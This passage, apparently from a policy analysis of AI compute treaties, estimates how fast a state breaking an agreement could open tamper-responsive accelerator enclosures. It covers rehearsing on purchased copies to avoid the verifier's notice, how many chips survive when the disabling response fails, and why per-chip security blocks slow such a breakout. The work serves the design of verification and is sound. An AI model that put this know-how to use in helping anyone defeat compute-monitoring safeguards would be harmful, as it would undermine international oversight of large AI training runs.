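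Suppose the state has 50 teams and each can open one enclosure a day without triggering the destructive response. With sealed racks, the teams would free 3,600 accelerators on the first day, more than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train V3, and the whole fleet of 100,000 in four weeks. If each accelerator had its own enclosure, they would need 41 days to free 2,048 and more than five years to free the fleet. Small enclosures would give other governments much more time to react, if opening one took as long as opening a rack. If the teams had a reusable method that opened each enclosure in ten minutes, they could free 2,048 separately enclosed accelerators in one working day.

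The state could also prepare in secret and then act openly. It might need to open only a few racks to develop its method. If d is 1%, opening five gives the verifier a 5% chance of noticing. If the state can buy or build copies of the enclosure to practise on, it doesn't have to touch a monitored rack until the day it leaves the agreement. The threat of discovery is the main protection against covert cheating, but it does very little to deter this preparation. The verifier could make practising harder by controlling who can buy the enclosures and accounting for every spare, though a state that helped design them could probably build its own.

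On the day of the attack, the number of working accelerators the state keeps depends on how reliably the enclosures disable them. If the response works on 95% of the racks, the state keeps about 5,000 accelerators, enough to repeat V3's training run in about 23 days if no efficiency is lost in splitting the work among them. To leave the state with fewer accelerators than DeepSeek used, the response would have to work on about 98% of the racks. A lower rate could be enough for a treaty that restricts only much larger runs, because at the speeds assumed earlier, 5,000 accelerators would take almost 16 years to complete a run of 10^27 operations.

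A reusable break is worse for the verifier here than in the covert case, because it can make the response fail on every rack at once. The most useful second layer is therefore one that the state has to defeat separately on each chip, such as Petrie's 10,000 security blocks. If disabling those blocks took one team a day per accelerator, the state would again need 41 days for a V3-sized group, even after opening all the racks. Existing accelerators have no such blocks, so a rack enclosure would be their only barrier.
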